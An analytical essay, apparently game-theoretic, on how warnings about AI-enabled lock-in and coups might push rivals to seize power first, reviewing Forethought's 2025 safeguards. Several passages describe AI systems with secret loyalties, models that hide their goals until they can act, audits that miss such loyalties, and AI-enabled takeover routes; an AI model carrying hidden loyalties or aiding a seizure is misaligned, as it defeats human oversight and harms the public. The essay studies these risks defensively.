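# How to Warn About AI-Enabled Lock-In Without Encouraging Pre-emptive Seizures of Power

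## Why a warning about permanent control can push rivals to act first

Lock-in means that whoever holds power can keep it indefinitely. No dictatorship has achieved it so far, because dictators die, soldiers and workers sometimes refuse to obey them, and foreign enemies sometimes bring them down. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove these limits. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the main reasons. If machines did nearly all economic and military work, the population would have no labour to withhold and no force to use against the regime. AI systems running a government could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler died. If a single group dominated the whole world, no outside power would be left to threaten it.

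Automation could make permanent control possible. Large undertakings have so far needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with a large workforce of AI systems would have far fewer people to persuade. If AI systems also took over AI research, one company or government might pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. None of this is certain, and 80,000 Hours also lists factors that make it less likely, such as commercial competition that spreads strong AI widely.

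A warning about permanent control will also reach heads of government, generals and AI company executives, including some of the people best placed to seize power. 80,000 Hours says that work on the problem could backfire if people who think everyone else is consolidating power grab it themselves first. That would be a pre-emptive seizure, one that an actor makes mainly because it fears a rival is about to take power. The 80,000 Hours overview covers this risk in only a couple of sentences, but Cold War theorists, who faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, worked out the logic in detail.

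### The security dilemma and the burglar

In a security dilemma, steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasts this with private life, where people can bar their windows and avoid dark streets without giving anyone but criminals reason to object. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

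Jervis traced the difficulty to the lack of any authority above states. Rival factions inside one country normally have such an authority above them, but not when they are struggling for control of the state itself, because the winner gets the courts, the police and the army.

Jervis started with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Jervis added a point that applies to warnings, which is that a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more afraid that he will leave. They then become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go.

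The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the classic analysis of how far this can go, in a chapter that began as a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each then has a motive to fire only because he fears the other has one, so one may shoot even though neither wants a shooting. Schelling pointed out that business partners face the same problem if either could run off with the joint assets, as do gang members when the police press some of them to talk.

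### Pre-emption and prevention, fear and ambition

An actor pre-empts when it believes an attack is imminent and wants to strike first. It acts preventively when no attack is imminent but power is shifting against it, so it would fare worse in a fight later than in one now. Bismarck called preventive war suicide from fear of death. Jervis notes that he also said no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

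European governments had both motives in 1914. The armies on each side believed that moving first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each side knew that the other believed it. Germany also saw no way to simply keep the position it had. Governments acted on these beliefs, but the war proved them wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. At sea, by contrast, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications ruled out a quick victory, and when war broke out each fleet prepared to defend itself.

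*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the preventive logic to the United States and China. States have fought before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but the paper gives several reasons to doubt that either country would do so over AI: both have nuclear weapons, a cyberattack might not stop the other's programme, and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. These reasons are weaker if one side can see that the other's AI systems are improving themselves at a runaway pace. Rendall and colleagues also observe that dismissing superintelligent AI makes states careless about losing control of it but may reduce the risk of preventive war. This is a problem for anyone who issues warnings, because a successful warning removes the complacency along with whatever protection it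 gave.

A warning about lock-in can supply either motive. Saying that the balance of power will soon tip permanently gives rivals a reason for prevention. If the warning also describes who might be tempted to seize control and how, a nervous listener may conclude that an attempt is near, which is a reason for pre-emption. The two motives call for different responses. Good evidence that a rival plans nothing this year may calm fears of an imminent attack, but it does little to reassure someone worried about later years because, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves.

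A faction may seize power out of ambition or fear. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) goes back to Hobbes, who held that men invade for gain, safety and reputation. Gain and safety, which correspond to ambition and fear, matter most here. An ambitious faction wants what power brings, while a frightened one would gladly leave things as they are if it could be sure that others would do the same. The two can look identical from outside, and a faction may well have both motives. Jervis thought the old question of whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to defend itself was partly misleading because, given what Germans believed about the offensive, war looked like the best route to both expansion and security.

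### A game with two factions

A simple game helps distinguish seizing power out of fear from seizing it out of ambition. Two factions each choose between holding back and trying to seize power, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one faction's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these payoffs, and only their order and the differences between them matter.

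| | Rival holds back | Rival seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Faction holds back** | R = 10 | L = 0 |
| **Faction seizes** | S = 20q − 5 | M = 3 |

If both factions hold back, power stays divided and each gets 10. If both try to seize power, each can expect 3 from the resulting fight. If only one tries, the other gets nothing. The expected payoff for the one that tries depends on q, its estimate of the chance that it will take power and keep it. Success is worth 15 and failure is worth −5, so the expected payoff is 15q − 5(1 − q) = 20q − 5.

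Let p be the probability that the rival will make an attempt. For a faction worried about pre-emption, p covers the next few days or weeks. For one thinking preventively, it covers the whole time until the chance to act has gone. Holding back is then worth (1 − p)R + pL on average, and seizing is worth (1 − p)S + pM. The first-mover incentive, which is how much better off the faction expects to be by seizing before its rival than by holding back, is the second figure minus the first. It is positive when

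p(M − L) > (1 − p)(R − S).

Solving for p gives the threshold belief, the probability of a rival's attempt above which the faction does better by seizing power itself:

p* = (R − S) / ((R − S) + (M − L)).

A faction loses R − S if it seizes power when its rival would have held back, and M − L if it holds back when its rival seizes. The larger R − S is relative to M − L, the more alarmed a faction must be before it moves. Schelling gave an equivalent criterion in a footnote, as a ratio between the loss from mistakenly attacking and the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. The formula holds as long as R exceeds S and M exceeds L, meaning that a faction would rather match its rival's choice.

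Suppose the faction puts its chance of success at 60%. Then S is 7, R − S is 3, M − L is 3, and p* is 3/6, or 50%. If the faction thinks its rival is 40% likely to attempt a seizure, it expects to lose 0.6 by attempting one itself, so it waits. If it raises that estimate to 60%, it expects to gain 0.6, so it makes the attempt, even though only its estimate of the rival has changed. As in the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, but it lasts only while each trusts the other enough.

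### What a warning does to the threshold

Someone who warns about AI-enabled lock-in typically argues that seizing power is becoming easier. The argument may be correct, and a legislature deciding on safeguards needs to hear it. But it may also lead a faction in the game to raise its estimate of q. If that estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, S rises from 7 to 9, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The faction now has reason to seize power even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will do nothing.

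The other common theme is that the losers would lose for ever, which lowers the reader's estimate of L. If L drops from 0 to −3 while q stays at 0.6, the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. Most warnings about lock-in make both points, and together they lower the threshold to 1/(1 + 6), about 14%. The argument over whether the United States should rush to develop the hydrogen bomb is a precedent. As Jervis recounts it, the programme's opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the weapon first. The two camps disagreed about L, and those who put it very low wanted to move at once.

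Warnings can also raise p directly, by making a rival's attempt seem more likely. Rendall and colleagues see this danger in talk of an AI race between the United States and China. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They quote President Trump's phrase "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a high S and a low L.

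How much damage a lower threshold does depends on the initial value of p, the chance of a rival's attempt. Schelling found that fear does not feed on itself between two players who calculate, contrary to the burglar story. In his example, joint restraint is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0, which puts the threshold at 50%. He then gave each side some chance of attacking for no good reason and let both sides know the figures. If both figures are 20%, each side can see that neither has reason to strike first, so neither has reason to become more afraid. If one side's figure exceeds 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. The model has no intermediate outcome. On this account, lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% does no harm among factions that put the chance of a rival's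 attempt at 10%, but it starts a fight among those that put it at 30%.

That reassuring result depends on both players calculating and knowing the figures. Schelling showed that the spiral returns if the burglar and the householder each become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, because each one's fear then increases the other's. It can also return for a body that decides by vote, since greater danger persuades more members to attack. It returns even for a perfectly rational player whose alarm is imperfect. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. As the fear of attack grows, it makes sense to set the alarm to go off more easily, which raises the chance of a mistaken attack on both sides. Factions watching each other for signs of an AI-enabled seizure of power would have poor alarms, because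 AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

Even without nerves or false alarms, the spiral returns when rivals don't know each other's character. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study a game in which each player may be a hawk, who always attacks, a dove, who never does, or a moderate, whose best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Neither player knows the other's type. When moderates prefer to match the other side, fear of the few hawks makes the most nervous moderates attack, fear of those moderates makes the next most nervous attack, and so on. The doves set off a similar chain towards restraint.

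The same thing can happen in the two-faction game. Suppose each faction thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is ruthless and will seize power regardless, and an 80% chance that it is calm, with the original threshold of 50%. Since 20% is below 50%, calm factions hold back. Now suppose a warning about lock-in persuades half of the calm factions and cuts their threshold to 14%. They now act, because the 20% chance of facing a ruthless rival is above their new threshold. This raises the chance that a rival will seize power to 60%, which is above the 50% threshold of the factions that never believed the warning, so they act too, because of its effect on others.

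Baliga and Sjöström add an outsider who can only make a public statement. The statement changes no payoffs, and everyone knows what the outsider wants. If the outsider is a provocateur, who wants one particular player to turn hawkish, the statement can still make both players more likely to attack. Both players, even the most hawkish types, are then worse off than they would be without the provocateur. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested a related set-up in the laboratory, in which an interested third party with private information sent a public message to two players in conflict. The senders did not use their messages strategically, but hawkish messages still made hawkish behaviour more likely, and dovish messages made it less likely. A researcher who warns about lock-in, unlike the provocateur, wants peace and has no secret knowledge of either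 side, so the model is not evidence that such warnings cause conflict. But the model and the experiment together cast doubt on the assumption that public statements are harmless between armed rivals.

### What each kind of reassurance changes

Reassurance means words or actions meant to convince a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. Here the term also covers anything else said or done to make restraint look like the better choice. Jervis listed five ways to make cooperation more likely: raise the gains from mutual restraint (R), reduce the loss from being exploited (L), lower the gains from exploiting the other side (S), increase the harm from mutual conflict (M), or strengthen each side's expectation that the other will cooperate (p). Each change in the table starts from the original case, where q is 0.6 and the threshold is 50%.

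| Reassurance | What changes | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| Seized power is unstable | q falls to 0.5, so S = 5 | 5/(5 + 3) = 62.5% |
| An attempt by both sides would ruin both | M falls to 1 | 3/(3 + 1) = 75% |
| Safeguards protect the side that holds back | L rises to 4 | None: holding back pays at any p |
| The rival will hold back | p falls | 50%, as before |

The table shows that the options work in different places. It does not rank them, because the size of each step depends on the numbers chosen.

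A faction that expects to soon lose any power it seizes has less reason to seize it, even if its rival does nothing. Arguing that seized power does not last therefore discourages seizures motivated by ambition as well as those motivated by fear. But this argument contradicts the warning that AI will make power permanent, so a speaker who makes both claims will have to say which actors each one applies to.

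An appeal to mutual ruin can deter a faction only if it thinks its rival might also try to seize power, because M matters only when both sides try. If a stronger appeal pushes M below L, so that a fight is worse than surrender, a faction's best reply to a rival who seizes is to hold back. At q = 0.6, this removes every reason to seize. But a faction that would also gain by seizing alone is then in a game of Chicken, where, as Jervis explains, each side does best by convincing the other that it will not back down.

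Safeguards that protect the side that holds back can make waiting its better choice whatever it believes about its rival, which no argument about odds can do. With L at 4, a faction whose rival attempts a seizure gets 4 by holding back and 3 by joining the fight. If the rival holds back, the faction gets 10 by also holding back and 7 by seizing. Jervis gives the example of a plan, from the last years of white rule in Rhodesia, to guarantee whites a fair price for their property if they left. Most were willing to stay if the others stayed, but they feared being among the last to leave. A guarantee for late leavers removes the reason to rush, even though it looks like an encouragement to go. For the same reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack.

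Such protection has to cover everybody. Jervis warned that a state which becomes invulnerable by being stronger than its neighbours gives them more to fear, since it can attack them safely. In a domestic example from 80,000 Hours, closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. That raises L for one side and q for the other. Symmetric safeguards, which bind every faction, including the one that proposes them, avoid this, and the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups proposed several. Schelling argued that protecting a rival can serve one's own interest, using the example of two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because only then can they do business. He also thought a side could benefit from reducing its own ability to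 launch a surprise attack, as long as the other side could see it doing so.

Telling a faction that its rival will hold back is meant to lower p without changing the threshold. If the faction's estimate of p falls from 60% to 40%, it waits. Khrushchev tried something similar during the Cuban missile crisis. While offering to withdraw his missiles, he stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet leadership knew it could not attack the United States successfully, so Kennedy had no need to strike first. But such statements are easy to make, and an actor with hostile aims would make them too. Rivals therefore look for a costly signal, an action that would require such an actor to give up too much. Reassurance can also be exploited, because a side that looks certain to cooperate, Jervis notes, invites the other to threaten a breakdown and ask for more.

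### When the rival's intentions no longer matter

All of this assumed that a faction prefers shared power to a bid for sole power at the odds it faces, which stops being true when q is high enough. The threshold falls to about 6% at q = 0.74 and to zero at q = 0.75, where S equals R. At q = 0.8, S is 11, so seizing yields 11 rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 3 rather than 0 if the rival seizes. The faction does better by seizing whatever the rival does. Even a fully believable promise of restraint from the rival, which would reduce p to zero, would not change its choice, because that choice no longer depends on fear of the rival.

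The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. When q is 0.8 on both sides, each faction gets 3 instead of the 10 it could have had. Research on AI competition often starts from this game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two countries that choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The comparison between S and R plays the same role in the game between the two factions.

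The standard way out of a Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat the game. Players who expect to meet again can punish a defection in the next round, and Jervis recommended splitting large bargains into small steps so that no single betrayal would do much harm. Lock-in, at least as it is defined, removes this solution, because a faction that has taken power permanently faces no next round. The more convincingly a speaker argues that control would be permanent, the more the contest looks like a game played only once.

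Safeguards on their own can even make reassurance about the rival harmful. If q stays at 0.8 and protection raises L to 4, the faction prefers to hold back when the rival seizes (4 against 3), but still prefers to seize when the rival holds back (11 against 10). It therefore seizes when it thinks the rival's attempt is less than 50% likely, and news that the rival is peaceful encourages it to do so. Baliga and Sjöström call a player with these preferences opportunistic. To restrain such a faction, S or R has to change, so that either its chance of success falls or shared power becomes worth more to it. For instance, if R rose to 12, with q at 0.8 and L back at 0, the faction would seize only if it thought the rival's attempt was more than 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, likely.

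Statesmen have erred in both directions when judging which kind of rival they faced. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that only a country with aggressive plans had cause to fear it. Jervis cites the exchange as a failure to see that the other side might be afraid. In the 1930s the British, with the origins of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair terms could satisfy. A warning about lock-in adds a further complication, because q is only an estimate. If a faction that started out merely frightened, with q at 0.7 and a threshold of 25%, finds the warning a little more persuasive and raises q to 0.8, it will start behaving like an ambitious one.

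## The 2025 warning about AI-enabled coups and the safeguards it proposed

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They thought the people most likely to try were heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of frontier AI projects, meaning the companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems. They were writing about AI much more capable than what existed then, able to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

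Like other warnings about lock-in, the report gives readers who accept it reason to raise q and lower L in the two-faction game. It also proposes safeguards that could reverse both changes, so its effect on a nervous faction depends partly on whether that faction expects anyone to adopt them.

### How AI could remove the need for accomplices

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought worries that AI systems could replace these people and obey a single leader. It doesn't expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make the systems follow the law. But presidents and chief executives have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, long before they think of a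 coup, and the threat of war could lead an army to deploy them without proper checks.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* why such systems would appeal to an autocrat. The most capable subordinates are also best placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help autocrats either watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. The title suggests some doubt about how well this would work. Gunitsky opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king merges with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams conspire against him.

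Forethought's second risk factor is secret loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the army or ministry that uses it while working for someone else. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to detect, but it expected detection to become harder, especially if one company's AI was far ahead of anything its auditors had. It thought company leaders were the most likely to create such loyalties, because they control how the systems are built.

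The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. If everyone had them, different groups could keep each other in check. But rising costs may reduce the number of frontier projects, and one may pull far ahead. Inside that project, secrecy and automation could leave only a few executives or officials with access to the best systems. By April 2025, only three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of AI systems. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

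The 2025 warning about AI-enabled coups proposed three kinds of safeguards: rules for how people may use AI, technical measures that enforce the rules, and steps that give many actors the means to stop a coup. The rules could go into laws, contracts between AI companies and governments, or model specifications, which are documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers train it to follow. Enforcement includes testing by independent groups and security that works even against a company's most senior executives. Giving other actors the means to stop a coup includes publishing what AI systems can do and sharing access to them. All of this has to be in place by the time AI can give real help to someone planning a coup.

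### Why powerful people might agree to limits

Some of the people who could block these safeguards are also among those who might seize power. Forethought responds with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing what position one will have in it. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power with AI, so even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want protection against it. If they agree now that no small group should be able to take over, they can hold each other to it later. 80,000 Hours is also hopeful, because it thinks most powerful people today could lose out to their rivals.

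A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that without safeguards someone is certain to seize power for good. Let w be a leader's estimate of the chance that he or she will be that person, V the value of ruling alone, L the value of being locked out, and R the value of shared power. Without safeguards the leader expects wV + (1 − w)L, and with them R. The leader should therefore support safeguards when

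w < (R − L) / (V − L).

With the values from the two-faction game (R = 10, L = 0, and 15 for successfully taking power), the limit is 10/15, or 67%. The argument is strong for a leader who is one of four equally placed contenders, because w is then 25% and the leader expects 3.75 without safeguards, compared with 10 with them.

The selfish case for safeguards weakens as leaders learn who is ahead. A leader whose w has reached 75% expects 11.25 without safeguards and has no selfish reason to want them. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of each other in capabilities, so the veil is still largely in place for the companies. But Cotra thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. That company's leader might know about the lead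 before anyone else, since companies had no duty to disclose what their internal systems could do when Forethought published its report. The leader, whose consent to safeguards matters most, would then be the first to lose the selfish motive for giving it, while everyone else still thought the race was open.

Leaders may also misjudge their own chances. If each of the four contenders believes they are 70% likely to win, each expects 10.5 without safeguards and so rejects safeguards, although at least three of the four must be wrong about their chances.

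The argument also assumes that leaders value security above ruling alone. If a leader puts the value of ruling alone at 50, perhaps because they think nobody else can be trusted with the future, the limit falls to 20%. Any one of four equal contenders, with a 25% chance of winning, would then prefer to gamble. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had publicly described a scenario in which one company shuts out every rival. Describing that outcome doesn't mean he wants it, and his other two endgames were different.

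Warnings about lock-in can give leaders more reason to support safeguards, but also more reason to strike first. If a warning persuades a leader that L is −3 rather than 0, the limit rises from 67% to 72%, so more leaders should want safeguards. In the two-faction game, however, the same change lowered the threshold for a pre-emptive seizure from 50% to 33%. It therefore matters a great deal whether safeguards are available when leaders hear the warning.

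A leader who isn't frightened at all may not bother with safeguards. If the chance that anyone will be able to seize power is only 10%, a contender with a w of 25% gains just 0.625 from safeguards that work perfectly, and Forethought accepts that some of its proposals would slow down research or create legal risk. Reducing these drawbacks is one way to win support, because leaders wouldn't have to be as alarmed to back the safeguards.

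Forethought makes a more modest argument that doesn't rely on leaders' foresight. Many people who would never set out to seize power might still take it if they had an easy opportunity. Safeguards that keep such opportunities from arising could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could dismantle them. Some would also be hard to dismantle. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information or their say in decisions. Laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove, which is a reason to pass some while the leading companies are still closely matched.

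### Which faction each safeguard binds

Few of Forethought's safeguards are fully symmetric. Most restrain some factions more than others, and several give someone new power.

A rule that AI systems must obey the law would make them refuse to help with a coup whether a president, a general or an executive gave the order, but in practice it favours whoever makes and interprets the law. A head of state with a compliant legislature can change the law. Governments also have legal powers that they seldom use in full for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use these selectively against opponents. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system would have to follow one of them, with the company that trained it having influenced which. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal, so Forethought wants separate rules against inserting secret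 loyalties or getting round a company's security.

Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command, so that a general could command large numbers of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates. Or it could require several officials to approve any order to a large group of weapons, and let a court veto unlawful ones. Both designs mainly constrain the head of state and the top commanders, and give more power to junior officers or judges. They protect less against senior officers acting together, who might be able to supply all the approvals themselves. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control. Whoever held it could disarm the government's defenders as well as a rebel force, so control of the switch would need to be shared too.

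Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the damage any one company could do through a secret loyalty. The suppliers would have to be independent, because if they all used one project's AI to design their products, that project could compromise all of them. The leading company would lose the most business under this rule, since it might otherwise supply everything. The rule helps that company's competitors and the government, which would no longer depend on a single firm. It does little to restrain a president who commands all the weapons regardless of who made them. It may also keep more companies competing, and 80,000 Hours regards competitive pressure as a major reason to expect companies to neglect safety.

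Sharing capabilities comes closest to protecting a side that holds back. Forethought would like the public to have AI good at strategy and general intellectual work, wherever this is safe. Where it isn't, access should still go to company employees, auditors, and representatives of all political parties. An opposition party with the same quality of AI advice as the government is harder to outmanoeuvre. In the two-faction game, that raises L for the opposition and lowers q for the government, and this protection would remain if the parties swapped places after an election.

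Other capabilities are too dangerous to share so widely. Forethought would keep military research in few hands and have several government bodies oversee it. It would give powerful hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, especially inside AI projects and the military. Forethought names both among the groups that might seize power, so the safeguard would temporarily strengthen the people it is supposed to restrain. To address this, it proposes that several parties monitor how they use the tools.

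Audits for secret loyalties constrain company executives, who have the best opportunity to build such loyalties into a model. A thorough audit needs access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and records of its development, so auditors and whoever appoints them would learn a lot about the most advanced systems. Letting the government pick the auditors would give officials that knowledge, but an audit by people the company picked may not reassure anyone. Auditors whose own AI is much weaker than the model they are checking could also miss a hidden loyalty and give a false sense of safety.

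One of the technical measures lets people check a model for tampering without gaining any control over it, so it gives hardly anyone new power. Developers can compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone inserted before the model was finished.

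Government oversight of companies is the clearest case of a one-sided safeguard, since it can help officials seize power. Forethought would balance it by giving the legislature as well as the executive the expertise to supervise AI projects, and by using contracts to restrict what governments may do with a company's AI. Each party to such a contract could veto especially dangerous projects. Combining oversight with these contracts would restrain both companies and governments, which is much closer to symmetric than either measure alone. But each side has a reason to accept only the measure that restrains the other. The two need to take effect together, because if officials got their powers of inspection years before they accepted any limits on their own use of AI, companies would have good grounds for alarm.

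### Backfire risks and a change of title

80,000 Hours describes two ways, besides a scramble for power, that work on the problem could backfire. The work could provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, and it could give power-seekers ideas by publicising how a small group might succeed. In the two-faction game, opposition blocks safeguards that would have raised L, ideas for seizing power raise q, and a scramble begins when people raise their estimates of p. These worries are reasonable, but 80,000 Hours gives no example of any of the three having happened.

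From this list, it concludes that people who doubt their own judgement about these risks, and have nobody to correct it, should probably work on something else. Others should prefer work that a power-seeker couldn't easily use, such as audits and transparency measures, over detailed accounts of how a seizure might unfold. Forethought's report contains some of both kinds of work, including several short fictional scenarios. It would have been hard to argue for safeguards without describing the danger, but a legislator needs little detail to follow the argument. For example, Forethought's table of proposed rules describes in a few words the kind of coup each rule would prevent.

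80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language. It says, for example, that "power grabs" sounds more inflammatory than "power concentration", and it had already made this change in the title of its own profile. The earlier version, *AI-enabled power grabs*, was a short page that drew largely on the Forethought report and sorted the danger by whether AI developers, military leaders or politicians might seize control. By late 2025, Hadshar's much longer profile, *Extreme power concentration*, had replaced it.

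The new profile doesn't explain the change of title. The advice about language suggests that 80,000 Hours wanted a softer title, but the subject had also grown. Hadshar added two routes to extreme concentration of power that don't require a seizure. In one, some people or companies become so rich that governments no longer matter much. In the other, the public loses its ability to understand events and organise a response. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration could come about without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an interview with her. "Power grabs" would have been too narrow a title for that, whatever its tone. The retitling is therefore weak evidence that 80,000 Hours softened its language to avoid a backfire, and no evidence about whether softer language works.

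The softening was also inconsistent. The new profile still has a section headed "AI-enabled power grabs", and in December 2025 a podcast carried the same article under the title *AI might let a few people control everything — permanently*. That title contains no accusation, so it gives a nervous faction little reason to think a rival is about to move. But it stresses that the loss would be permanent, which lowers L. In the two-faction game, either the expectation that a rival will move or the fear of a worse loss can lead a faction to seize power.

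Milder wording also has a drawback, because "concentration" can sound like something that happens by itself, whereas most of the safeguards have to restrain people in particular offices. A legislator who never hears that a president or chief executive might abuse AI has less reason to limit what either can do with it.

### Naming a rival and naming one's own side

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warns about both a foreign rival and his own industry. He begins with principles for discussing AI risk. He rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, and calls for sober discussion that is open about uncertainty. He supports voluntary action by companies and government rules that "bind everyone", but wants those rules to be limited because regulation often backfires.

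Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passages of Amodei's essay about who might misuse powerful AI. Amodei describes China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and notes that its autocratic government runs a high-tech surveillance state. After discussing authoritarian governments, he adds that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

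An American official who reads the passage about China has reason to raise p. A Chinese official who reads it may conclude that Americans expect an attempt and that they might act first to prevent it. The passage about companies makes the essay harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors, and other companies can quote it when they ask Anthropic to accept limits. On its own, though, it commits Anthropic to very little, and an executive who secretly hoped to seize power could write the same sentence. The passage would be more credible if Anthropic accepted inspections or restrictions that such an executive could not accept without giving up that plan.

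Forethought names offices rather than people or countries. Its analysis covers both democracies and autocracies, although its proposals are meant for democracies, and it says that the country at the frontier of AI is currently the United States and might later be China. A president who reads the report will find both company leaders and presidents described as dangerous. This even-handedness is limited because there is only one American president and only a few leading AI companies, so naming the offices comes close to naming the people who hold them.

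A warning that names only a foreign rival can also increase the danger at home, because the audience hears only the arguments for centralising AI development. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it and merges all American AI development into one secret project. The company executives on the project's council gradually become powerful enough to take it over. Forethought argues that a single project would remove many safeguards at once. The armed forces would depend on one source of AI, and nobody outside the project would have comparable systems to check for secret loyalties. Forethought accepts that a merger could also reduce racing between companies and improve security, but recommends one only if it is necessary to reduce other risks.

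### Publishing a ranked list of likely seizers

In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter carried numerical estimates of these dangers, which nonplus (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong as *Paths to extreme power concentration*. If superintelligent AI arrives this century and its developers can make it reliably do what the people in control intend, nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that a group smaller than 25 gains control of the future. The figures are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

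Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because a company's government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

If these estimates are roughly right, they can help legislators judge which of the 2025 safeguards matter most. Government oversight of companies addresses the smaller part of the danger and could add to the larger part. Contracts between companies and governments work only while the two distrust each other, so they offer little protection if a president and a chief executive work together. Access for opposition parties, independent courts and several competing suppliers would matter more then, because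 they don't depend on either of them objecting.

The people on the list can read it too. A head of government learns that an informed observer considers the office unusually well placed to seize power, which may raise q. They may also become less afraid of company leaders, who would struggle to get past the government, and that lowers p. For a company leader the effects are roughly reversed, because acting alone looks less promising but the government looks more threatening. An alliance with the head of government might then seem the best protection, especially if a competitor could get there first. That would push the company towards one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely. The other route is an autocracy overtaking the democracies, and learning this gives democracies a reason to speed up or to interfere with the autocracy's programme.

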